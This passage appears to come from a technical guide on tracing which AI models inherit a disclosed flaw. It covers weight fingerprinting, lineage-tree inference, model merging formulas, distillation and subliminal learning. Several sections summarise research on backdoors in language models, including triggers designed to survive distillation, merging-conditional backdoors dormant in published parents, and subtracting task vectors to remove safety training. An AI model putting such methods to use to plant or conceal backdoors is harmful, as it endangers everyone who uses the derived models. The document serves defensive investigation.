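A more practical safeguard is to run Zhu and colleagues' permutation test on every match, since its false positive rate is known. One layer is enough for a valid p-value, and a feed-forward matrix from a model like Llama-2-7B is only about 90 MB. A larger search needs a stricter cut-off, because a cut-off of 0.01 would let through about 40 of 4,000 unrelated models. One in a million would almost certainly let through none of them.

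Models that score between 50% and 90% are undecided, and a search for a flaw should list them as doubtful candidates, which adds to the work. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this range as empty in their results, but their highest-scoring unrelated pair got 66%. If one unrelated model in 107 fell into this range, 145,000 scans would add about 1,400 doubtful candidates to the list.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

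Cisco's comparison tool launched in 2026 with a larger catalogue of about 150 base models from more than 45 families. The tool computes eight signals. One compares the architecture settings in the models' configuration files, two compare the tokenizers but don't affect the verdict, and five compare the weights. The weight signals cover the vectors that represent tokens, the lengths of those vectors, the normalisation weights, how the size of the weights varies with depth, and the layers themselves.

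A scan with Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* first narrows the catalogue to bases of similar size and then compares architecture settings. According to the kit's documentation, a close enough match in these settings produces the verdict "Confirmed Match", regardless of the weights. This contradicts Cisco's own rule that sharing an architecture doesn't link two models. The two copies of OLMo that Zhu and colleagues trained separately would presumably get this verdict. An investigator should look at the five weight signals separately rather than rely on the combined verdict. They should also download and install the catalogue's weight fingerprints, which come separately, because without them a scan uses only settings and tokenizers.

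On Cisco's 111 test pairs, the kit had an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, according to Help Net Security. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy. The percentages fit three missed links and one false match. However, Cisco attributes the four errors to drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into 4 narrower layers or rebuilding the vocabulary before further pretraining. That explanation would suggest that all four were missed links.

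One false match among 56 unrelated pairs is consistent with a true rate as high as 8%. Cisco used the same 111 pairs to set the importance of each signal, so the kit may do worse on new models. When the kit can't compute a signal, it bases the score on the others, so one or two misleading similarities can count for more and may produce false matches.

### Telling a parent from a child or a sibling

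Like the pairwise tests, these tools can place a model in a family but can't show which member came first. *ZipLLM* (2025) describes a compact storage system that groups models of the same shape into a family if fewer than about six bits per weight differ. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 differ by about four, so the system puts them in the same family.

The order hardly matters if the flaw is in the base at the root of the family. If it first appeared in a derivative such as Vicuna, the investigator has to separate that model's descendants from its parent and siblings.

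When one model derives from another, their upload dates usually show which is the parent. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, examined over 400,000 documented parent–child pairs and found that the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of them. But dates can't distinguish a parent from an older sibling.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family. In an example with two weights per model, the parent is at (0, 0) and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the fine-tune at (1, 0) are (−1, 0) to the parent and (−1, 1) to the other fine-tune, so their cosine is 0.71. This cosine is higher because both directions include the step back to the parent.

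To classify a pair, the method computes this cosine from each of the two models, using the same third model. If one cosine is low and the other high, the model with the low cosine is probably the parent. If both are high, the models are probably siblings.

On 176 language models in 16 families, the method picked the right parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. It found the root of 15 families, and a variant that compares only the main directions of change found all 16. It was less accurate at telling parent–child pairs from sibling pairs, averaging 82.4% across the two types. The method can also fail if a child has changed much less than the third model. If the child has changed a tenth as much, a cosine above 0.05 between the two models' updates reverses the answer. Li and colleagues took the families and the correct answers from declared records, so the results may not hold for models whose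 makers hid their origin.

An investigator can also infer the direction of descent without the weights if the models output the probability of a given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later fine-tunes tend to keep the gain. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to infer descent. If model A has improved on legal text, and model B on both legal and medical text, B probably descends from A. In 25 small family trees that the researchers built, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when tested with the training examples. It needs a list of every fine-tuning task and every model in the tree, which an investigator will rarely have.

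### Rebuilding a family tree

The method that Horwitz and colleagues published in 2024, MoTHer, arranges a whole group of models at once. It assumes that a model's parent is usually its nearest relative by weight distance. For the direction of each link it uses kurtosis, a measure of how many weights are extreme:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight in the layer, and E means the average. In the researchers' experiments, kurtosis rose during general pretraining and fell during fine-tuning for a particular task, so a fine-tune should have lower kurtosis than its parent.

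Suppose models A, B and C have kurtosis 5.0, 4.6 and 4.5. The distance is 4 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 6 between A and C. MoTHer adds a penalty of about 30% of the average distance, here 1.3, to any link from lower kurtosis to higher. The chain from A to B to C totals 4 + 3 = 7. Making B the parent of both A and C adds up to 4 + 1.3 + 3 = 8.3, because the link from B to A goes from lower kurtosis to higher. MoTHer picks the tree with the lowest total, here the chain.

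For LoRA fine-tunes, the method replaces distance with rank, the number of independent directions in which two matrices differ. A rank-16 fine-tune differs from its base by a rank of at most 16, while two such fine-tunes of the same base can differ from each other by a rank of up to 32, which makes siblings easier to recognise. On one set of 105 image models whose adapters had varying ranks, using rank raised accuracy from 78% to 100%.

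MoTHer also got 94% of links right on 105 fully fine-tuned image models, and 79% in a deeper tree of 121. Horwitz and colleagues had trained all of these fine-tunes. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, MoTHer made one mistake, placing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling. The researchers had to specify that these versions came from further general training, which raises kurtosis instead of lowering it. An investigator may not know which kind of training an undocumented model had.

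The 2025 Model Atlas study tested MoTHer on three larger families from Hugging Face, alongside a new method and a crude rule that assigns the same popular parent to every model. The table shows the percentage of models for which each method found the right parent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same popular parent for all | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
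| Model Atlas | 79% | 80% | 85% |

For the Atlas, Horwitz and colleagues replaced kurtosis with upload dates and added rules based on how people use the hub. They found that 99.41% of quantised models had no children, so their method never assigns children to a quantised model. Removing this rule lowered accuracy on the Llama family from 80% to 37%. A similar rule for exact duplicates helped in the two language families but lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion from 89% to 85%.

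Another rule covers models whose weights are very close. Successive stages of one training run form a chain, in which the models closest in weights were also uploaded closest in time. Models trained from the same parent with different settings form a fan, in which upload times follow weight distances less closely. The method checks which pattern fits a model's five nearest neighbours before choosing its parent. For merges, it uses the parents listed on the model card, where available.

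An accuracy of 80% per link is too low to rule out that a model is affected. If errors were independent, all three links between a flawed derivative and its great-grandchild would be correct 51% of the time, and one wrong link can add a whole branch to the list of affected models or remove it. Deleted parents cause more mistakes, because the method can only choose among models that are still available. Of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified for the Atlas, 1,612 were no longer on the hub. The three families also came from documented links, so the test measured how well the method arranges known relatives. It would be safer to treat every family member uploaded after the flawed derivative as a candidate and use the tree to decide which to test first.

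### Checking one claimed parent

A slower method checks whether one model is the direct parent of another. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, a paper from the USENIX Security conference, construct a third model from the weights of the supposed parent and child:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the parent and child, and θ₀ is the weights the parent's own training started from. The constructed model is meant to represent what the parent lost or changed during fine-tuning. The researchers asked each of the three models 300 questions, five times each. They used a small trained network to combine the answers from the child and the constructed model. If the claimed link is real, the combination should resemble the parent's answers.

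The resemblance fades with each generation. In families of small image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent, 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, and no more than 0.20 for unrelated models. In the Llama 3 family, a random parent-child pair outscored a random pair without a direct link 97.7% of the time. The method could therefore help show whether an important model came from the flawed derivative or from an earlier ancestor.

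Shang and colleagues report a recall of 97% for detecting any line of descent in the Llama-3.1-8B family and 99% in the Qwen2.5-1.5B family, with false positive rates of 2% and 1%. A 2% rate may be tolerable when checking a single claim, but it would mean 2,900 false matches among 145,000 models. Collecting 1,500 answers from each model would also take much longer than sampling its weights.

The method also needs the parent's starting weights, which publishers rarely release. Those for Llama-3.1-8B weren't available, so the researchers used the finished base model as the starting point and tested its fine-tunes as parents. Recall was lower after drastic changes to a model. It fell from 99% to 76% when the researchers distilled a fine-tuned image classifier into a smaller network, and to 36% when the distilled copy was less accurate. Heavy pruning also lowered recall, especially for language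 models and image generators.

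## Merged models with several parents

An investigator can trace the ancestry of a fine-tuned or quantised model along a single line because it has one parent. A merged model has two or more, and may have inherited a flaw from any of them. Merging needs no training, only arithmetic on the weight files, which free tools such as mergekit can perform. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports experiments in which merged language models outperformed all their parents, which helps explain why people have published thousands of them.

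### How merging combines weights

The simplest method is a weighted average. If W₁ and W₂ are the same matrix in two parents, and the shares α₁ and α₂ add up to 1, the merged matrix is

W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂

Averaging two parents in equal shares turns weights of 0.30 and 0.34 into 0.32. The parents need matrices of the same shape, and in practice they nearly always come from the same base model. Separately trained models have their hidden units in different orders, so averaging their weights would mix unrelated units.

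Task arithmetic starts from the shared base, B, and adds a chosen amount of each parent's changes. A parent's changes, W₁ − B, are its task vector. *EverTracer* (2025) gives the formula, which for two parents is

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

If λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1, the result is an ordinary average, but they don't have to. With both at 0.8, the merge has 80% of each parent's changes, which is impossible with an average. A negative λ subtracts a parent's changes, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people can remove a model's safety training this way.

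Spherical interpolation, or slerp, moves along an arc between two parents instead of a straight line. For parents at an angle Ω and a position t between 0 and 1,

W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] W₂

For most real merges, slerp (spherical linear interpolation) gives nearly the same result as averaging the parents' weights. Fine-tunes of one base typically have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, which means the angle between their weights is about 8 degrees or less. At the halfway point, slerp then multiplies each parent's weights by at most 0.501, compared with 0.5 for an average. If the weights were at right angles, it would multiply them by 0.707.

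TIES and DARE remove some of the parents' changes before combining them. TIES sets the smallest changes to zero, then finds whether the positive or negative changes to each weight are larger in total and averages only those. If three parents changed a weight by +0.05, +0.03 and −0.02, TIES averages the two positive changes to get +0.04, while a plain average of all three would give +0.02. DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a density of 0.6, it keeps 60% of the changes and divides them by 0.6, so a change of 0.03 becomes either 0.05 or 0. With both methods, a parent's actual contribution varies from weight to weight, whatever share the recipe gives it.

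Some developers merge models by stacking layers from several of them instead of combining their weights. Each layer comes from one parent, and the merged model has more layers than any parent.

### Whose flaws a merge can inherit

Suppose the parents differ from their shared base by D₁ and D₂. Their average is

α₁(B + D₁) + α₂(B + D₂) = B + α₁D₁ + α₂D₂

A merged model contains the full base whatever the parents' shares, so merging does not dilute a flaw in the base. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) likewise found that weaknesses of a shared pretrained model carried over to merges of its fine-tunes. A flaw that first appeared in one parent is part of D₁ or D₂, so the merged model gets only a fraction of it.

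Merging two fine-tunes could bring back a flaw in the base model that both had lost. If each lost it through different changes to the weights, their average contains only half of each set of changes, which may not be enough to suppress the flaw. An investigator shouldn't remove a merge from the list just because both of its parents passed the test.

BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, a merge of models from the Llama 3.2 series, has 65 declared parents, the most that Chen and colleagues found. A flaw disclosed in any of the 65 would make the merge a candidate, even though equal shares would be only about 1.5% each. A quantised copy of the merge also lists the 65 parents, presumably because its uploader copied the list instead of entering the merge itself. A search from any of the 65 would find this copy, but a search for the merge's children might miss it. If the maker of a merge lists only some of its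 parents, a search from an unlisted parent will not find the merge.

Merges make up only 2.4% of derivatives in Chen and colleagues' data but dominate 48.5% of chains, because each route to a merge counts as a separate chain.

In a hypothetical set of 600 derivatives, 582 are direct fine-tunes that nobody has built on, and each forms a one-step chain. Two more are fine-tunes of a single base. Someone merges those two in two slightly different ways, merges the two results in two ways, and continues for eight rounds in total. This adds 16 merges, but the number of routes to each new merge doubles every round, so 2⁸ = 256 routes lead to each of the last two. Merges are 2.7% of the derivatives, but merging is the main operation in 512 of the 1,094 chains, or 47%.

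The number of chains is a poor guide to how much of an ancestor remains. When models are averaged with no training in between, each chain contributes the product of the shares along it, and the ancestor's total share is the sum of these contributions. In the example, if every share is one half, each chain contributes 1/256. Half of the 256 chains start from each of the two original fine-tunes, so each still has a share of one half after eight rounds. One real chain, starting from recoilme-gemma-2-9B-v0.2, has 23 successive merges. If its first model entered by that chain alone and each merge halved its share, about one part in eight million would remain.

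A disclosure creates more of this work in some model families than in others. Merging accounted for 18% of the operations in the Mistral-7B v0.1 family, but only 0.01% in the family of DistilBERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words.

### Recovering the recipe from the weights

If the model card doesn't give each parent's share, an investigator can estimate the shares from the weights. modelDNA samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so a merge's sample combines its parents' samples in the same proportions as the full merge combines the parents' full weights.

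Fitting the merge directly to its parents works badly. The parents are almost identical lists of numbers, so very different shares fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the shares, including one for the base, to add up to 1. If y is the merge's sample, x₀ the base's, and x₁ and x₂ the parents', then

y = (1 − α₁ − α₂)x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Subtracting x₀ from both sides leaves only the differences from the base:

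y − x₀ = α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

An example with three weights per model shows how this works.

| Model | Weights | Difference from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| First parent | (1.2, 1, 1) | (0.2, 0, 0) |
| Second parent | (1, 1.4, 1) | (0, 0.4, 0) |
| Merge | (1.06, 1.28, 1) | (0.06, 0.28, 0) |

Only the first parent changed the first weight, so its share is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. Only the second parent changed the second weight, so its share is 0.28 / 0.4 = 0.7. These shares add up to 1, so the base's share is zero. In a real model no shares fit every weight exactly, so the tool picks the shares with the smallest total squared error. The fit is stable because separate fine-tunes usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, as the two parents do here.

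The tool produces shares for any set of candidates, so it must also check whether the model is a merge at all. It measures the fraction of the best single candidate's error that is removed by combining several candidates. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge that someone later fine-tuned scores around 0.4. A sibling of one of the candidates still scores around 0.25 even though it isn't a merge, because an extra candidate always improves the fit a little. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30.

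They checked the method on three models with known recipes. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The tool classified it as a merge, with a score of 0.78, and its estimates of the proportions in each layer correlated with the published recipe at 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices. The parents' overall shares were 0.644 and 0.356, but individual layers can differ greatly from these. According to the recipe, the first layer takes its attention matrices entirely from one parent and its feed-forward matrices entirely from the other, and the last layer does the reverse. If researchers know which layers contain a flaw, the parents' shares in those layers are more informative than the overall shares.

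Monarch-7B merges three models using a combination of DARE and TIES, with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but labelled the result ambiguous because its evidence score was only 0.219. DARE's random deletions add errors about as large as the parents' own changes, which limits how well any mixture can fit. Requiring a score of 0.30 would have excluded a real merge whose estimated shares were nearly correct.

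The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B and is not a merge of the candidates. When the candidates were Monarch-7B and two decoys, the tool assigned Monarch-7B a share of 1.000. When the list contained older ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the tool assigned one of the grandparents a share of 0.44. It correctly did not classify the model as a merge, but a reader could easily mistake 0.44 for the grandparent's proportion in one.

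These three successes show that the arithmetic works on published models, but they are too few to give an error rate, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe several cases the method can't resolve. If two candidates are close siblings, with changes that point in almost the same direction, the tool can estimate their combined share but not each one's share. If a parent is missing from the list, the tool may attribute part of its share to the others. The tool rejects merges made by stacking layers, because their layers no longer line up with those of the parents. Someone also has to supply the candidates. The ordinary scan flags a possible merge only when it finds ancestors in two different families, but most merges have parents from one family.

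After a disclosure, the investigator knows at least one candidate parent, the flawed model, and may not need to know the others. In the three-weight example, a fit with only the base and the first parent still gives 0.3, because the second parent's changes are unrelated to the first's. So a clearly positive share is a good reason to list a model even if its other parents are unknown. It doesn't prove that the model descends from the flawed one, since a sibling with similar training would also get a positive share.

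Other weight and activation tests help less with this question. Tang and colleagues compared EvoLLM-JP-7B with the three models merged to make it, and most methods found it similar to all three. But all three are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, so much of that similarity may come from the base. Li and colleagues developed a method for determining which of two models descends from the other, and tested it on merges of two models from one family. Using a single third model for comparison, the method correctly identified the merge as a descendant of the family's root model about 96% to 97% of the time, but it did not identify the two parents.

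### What merging does to a flaw

Chen and colleagues measured three risks in eight groups of published models, each made up of a merged model and its parents. The risks were hallucination, complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and following instructions hidden in the input. The merged models usually scored close to their best or worst parent, and rarely near the parents' average. For example, the merged model's hallucination rate was near that of the best parent in two groups and almost matched that of the worst in another.

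Chen and colleagues tested only eight groups, and most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 series. If a merge's score fell at random between its two parents' scores, it would be closer to one of them than to their average half the time. They also compared each merge with the unweighted average, but a merge with an 80% share of one parent should score near that parent anyway. Their result is a good reason not to estimate a merge's risk by averaging, but we can't tell from it how often a flaw survives.

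Controlled experiments are more informative, because the researchers know each parent's share and the flaw. Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a way to remove backdoors. They gave small text classifiers five kinds of backdoor and averaged each classifier equally with a clean model. One backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 35%, while another's fell only from 98% to 66%.

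Some of the attacker's remaining success came from ordinary mistakes, since even the clean model gave the attacker's preferred answer in 4% to 41% of cases. Above that baseline, merging in equal shares preserved about 28% to 58% of the backdoor's effect. When Arora and colleagues averaged the clean model with all five backdoored ones, with a share of one sixth each, every success rate fell to within 11 points of the clean model's. *BadJudge* (2025) also reports that merging with a coefficient of 0.5 dilutes backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers.

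*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) isolated the weight changes that made up a backdoor in image models and added them to a clean model in growing amounts. The backdoor's success rate rose sharply, while accuracy on normal images hardly changed. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore not reveal whether a merged model had received enough of the backdoor for it to work.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Zhou and Rodolà used adapters whose training on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, had also made the models misaligned on unrelated questions. They merged a flawed adapter either with a clean one, scaled to make equally large changes, or with another adapter that had the same broad misalignment. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

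| Share of the flawed adapter | Qwen2.5-14B, clean partner | Qwen2.5-14B, partner with the same flaw | Llama-3.1-8B, clean partner | Llama-3.1-8B, partner with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 80% | 62% | 91% | 45% | 86% |
| 70% | 37% | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| 60% | 10% | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |
| 40% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 91% |

When the flawed adapter was merged with a clean partner, the flaw disappeared much faster than the adapter's share of the merge fell. The share made almost no difference when the partner had the same flaw. The two flawed adapters had learned from different data, one on medicine and one on finance, so a search by lineage from either would not lead to the other. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the partners also had backdoors, but different ones, and the flaws still diluted one another.

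The narrow behaviour that the adapter learned directly lasted longer than the broad misalignment. With the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B at a share of 60%, 37% of the bad medical advice remained, compared with 10% of the general misalignment. Someone who tested such a merge only with general questions might clear it even though it still gave dangerous medical answers.

The merging method also affected how much misalignment remained. In a separate comparison on the same model, an average with a 90% share of the flawed adapter kept 85% of the broad misalignment, while TIES kept only 48%. All these merges combined adapters, and Zhou and Rodolà did not test whether merges of full models behave the same way.

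A merge that gives its parents equal shares can still favor the parent with the larger changes. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model, one to refuse harmful requests and the other to grade how harmful a request was. They then merged the two in equal shares by four methods. The merged models refused 81% to 85% of attacks, compared with 88% for the refusal model, but accuracy at grading fell from 77% to at most 13%. The refusal model had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, and the refusal model's changes were four to five times as large.

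Size didn't fully explain the result. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, three of the four methods still destroyed the ability to grade. The fourth, DARE with TIES, kept a little more of it (20%) but lost most of the refusals. These were useful abilities, but merging affects flaws in the same way.

A parent can have the larger share of a merge and still pass on little of its behaviour. *BYOL* (2026) describes a merge of a general model with a specialist in Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi. The specialist did worse than the general model on tests of bias and toxicity, but the merge scored about as well as the general model, even though the specialist's share was 0.6. By contrast, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when instruction-tuned models were merged with their own bases, toxicity scores worsened towards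 the base's level as the base's share grew. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat in the same merges, probably because both parents already had that knowledge.

A merged model can be unsafe even if each of its parents passed safety tests. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can create such parents deliberately. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a backdoor that was inactive in the published parent but worked in over 91% of attempts after merging, at every mixing strength tested from 0.4 to 1.4. Within that range, the parent's share of the merge is almost no help in predicting whether a flaw like this will affect the merged model.

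### How far to rely on a parent's share

If the flaw began in the shared base, estimating the parents' shares before testing is pointless, because every merge in the family received the base in full. The shares matter when the flaw began in one parent and the others are clean. With the same flaw, parents and merging method, a merge with a larger share of the flawed parent usually keeps more of the flaw, so the shares help in deciding which of several similar merges to test first.

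The flawed parent's share of a merged model doesn't provide a safe cut-off for giving the model low priority. At a share of one half, about 1% of the misalignment survived in one experiment and over half of a backdoor's effect survived in another. The share combined with the size of the flawed parent's changes would be a better guide, and an investigator can estimate both from sampled weights. But these estimates would not show whether another parent has the same flaw, so the investigator should look up the other parents before giving a merge with a small share low priority.

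The test should use the exact behaviour described in the disclosure, since broader symptoms may disappear before that behaviour does. A merge that passes can come off the list of affected models, but its descendants should stay on the list of candidates, because someone may have merged it with another derivative of the flawed parent, which would raise that parent's share.

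## Models trained on another model's outputs

A merged model contains part of each parent's weights. A model can also pick up another model's behaviour without containing any of its weights, if its developers trained it on that model's outputs.

### Teachers, data generators, filters and judges

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers a certain question "yes" with a probability of 70% and "no" with 30%. A developer who can read these probabilities adjusts the student to match them, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

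D = Σ p_T(v) ln [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token v. A student that gives each answer 50% scores 0.082, and a perfect imitation scores 0.

A developer who can't read the probabilities can fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers instead. A thousand answers to the question would include about 700 yeses and 300 noes, so the student learns nearly the same thing. Text that a model writes for use in training is called synthetic data.

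A model can also influence another model's training without writing any of the text. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 partly on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A small classifier, trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, chose the pages. If Llama had consistently overrated pages with a certain kind of error, SmolLM3 would have been trained on more of those pages. Developers also use models as judges to score a student model's answers during training, so that the student produces more of the kind that scores well.

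### Why the weights show no link

If a student model started from its own random weights, its weights don't derive from its teacher's, and comparing the two sets of weights correctly shows this. For example, Zhu and colleagues' permutation test tests whether two models number their hidden units the same way, and a student can't learn that numbering from its teacher's outputs.

Many students start from a published model instead. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text from DeepSeek-R1. A weight comparison would match it to Qwen but not to R1, although a flaw could have come from either. Other developers build the student from some of the teacher's layers. The student is then also a derivative of the teacher, and weight tests may find the inherited layers.

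### Tracing dependencies through documents

An investigator has to find the other students mainly from what developers have written. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system that uses the AI agent Claude Code to read this material. It collects a model's official papers, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts, and lists every model and dataset they mention. It then matches each name to a release as specifically as the evidence supports, since a paper may give only a name like "Olmo 3 32B", which could mean several sets of weights. It records each dependency with a description and a supporting excerpt, then repeats the process for every model and dataset it has found.

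The researchers audited four well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the research institute Ai2, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 verified links in the four investigations. The best general-purpose system, GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt, found 314. ModSleuth's total rises to 1,654 if links found while investigating one release are also counted for the other releases they lie upstream of.

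| Kind of link | Verified links |
|---|---|
| Training on a dataset | 813 |
| Generating, filtering, rewriting or otherwise processing training data | 350 |
| Weight lineage | 28 |
| Evaluations and trial runs that guided development | 360 |
| Borrowed methods | 103 |

Only 28 of the 1,191 links that affected training directly (the first three rows) were weight lineage. But these counts don't measure influence, because a fine-tune inherits billions of weights through one link, while a filter may change a small part of one dataset.

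Some of the links took several steps to uncover. DR Tulu's main paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data, but an appendix mentions data from another Ai2 system, ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. This is good evidence that DR Tulu depends on Claude, but not proof, since whoever generated the data could have changed the default. Model cards alone would have been a poor source, because about 60% of the 9,112 links in ModSleuth's full graph had no support from any Hugging Face card.

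Adhikesaven and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for ModSleuth. They had another Claude model check the links by reading the cited evidence and searching the web, and they counted only the links it judged verified. Because both models are Claude models, they may make some of the same mistakes. The researchers also tried to compile a complete list of links by hand for comparison, but gave up after many hours on a single model. So although ModSleuth finds more links than its rivals, we don't know what share of the true links it finds.

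ModSleuth starts from one model and finds what went into it, whereas after a disclosure the investigator needs to find everything that used the flawed model. Following its recorded links in reverse helps a little. Its graph includes 167 models and datasets that used a Qwen model directly in their training or data preparation, but these are only the ones found in four audits. An investigator could also look for datasets whose cards name the flawed model as a generator, and then for models trained on those datasets. This would miss most of the affected models, because few models have a dataset listed on the hub.

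The graph by Adhikesaven and colleagues omits undocumented use entirely. They call it a lower bound and warn that a model such as Qwen3 may seem to have few dependencies only because its developers disclosed little. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues propose testing for distillation directly. Their method needs the student's weights and access to the suspected teacher, but not the training data. Because it is designed for distillation, it may not detect a model that was used only to filter or score the training data.

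### Whether backdoors pass to a student

A flaw that appears in a teacher model's ordinary outputs can easily reach a student model trained on them. If a tenth of the programs the teacher writes contain a security hole, a tenth of the programs in the resulting dataset will too, unless someone removes the flawed ones.

A backdoor is harder to pass on, because a dataset without the trigger contains no examples of the bad behaviour. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), standard backdoors worked in about 20% of attempts on the teacher models, but in less than 6% of attempts on student models distilled with clean data.

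Attackers can design backdoors to survive distillation. In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one that passed to small student models through clean data, and *Pay Attention to the Triggers* describes another. An investigator can give student models low priority if the backdoor is standard, but not if whoever planted it may have expected people to distil the model.

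### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, which came from the same base model as the teacher, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

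A toy model with two weights shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the base's weights are 2 and 3, its answer to number prompts is their sum, and its preference for owls increases with the first weight alone. Training a teacher from this base to prefer owls more raises its first weight to 2.4, so its answer to number prompts rises from 5 to 5.4. A student that starts from the same base and learns to answer 5.4 raises its weights to 2.2 and 3.2, because both affect the sum equally. The higher first weight also strengthens the student's preference for owls, though nobody trained it on owls. In an unrelated student, the weights that affect numbers may not affect its preference for owls.

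Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions, including that the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The proof doesn't establish how far the student will move, and later experiments have given conflicting results on that.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and none at all in Llama 3.1. Transfer also depended on the system prompt (standing instructions). One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, compared with 13% with no system prompt and 9% before training.

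Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each adapter size. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more data, so the effect isn't limited to adapters. In a search for affected models, a large synthetic dataset is therefore a greater concern than a small one.

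The effect also has limits when the teacher and student share a base model. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original method worked well on only one of four models, and failed for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to models that process images, again with a teacher and student that share a base model.

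### Transfer between unrelated models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some between small models with known training histories. Tang and colleagues compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

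| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not essential, but without one the effect was usually small. The second row casts doubt on Cisco's rule that separate training runs from one random seed are unrelated. The Pythia models in that row share a seed but no trained weights, yet they passed on preferences more strongly than models with different seeds. The OLMo models did not show this pattern.

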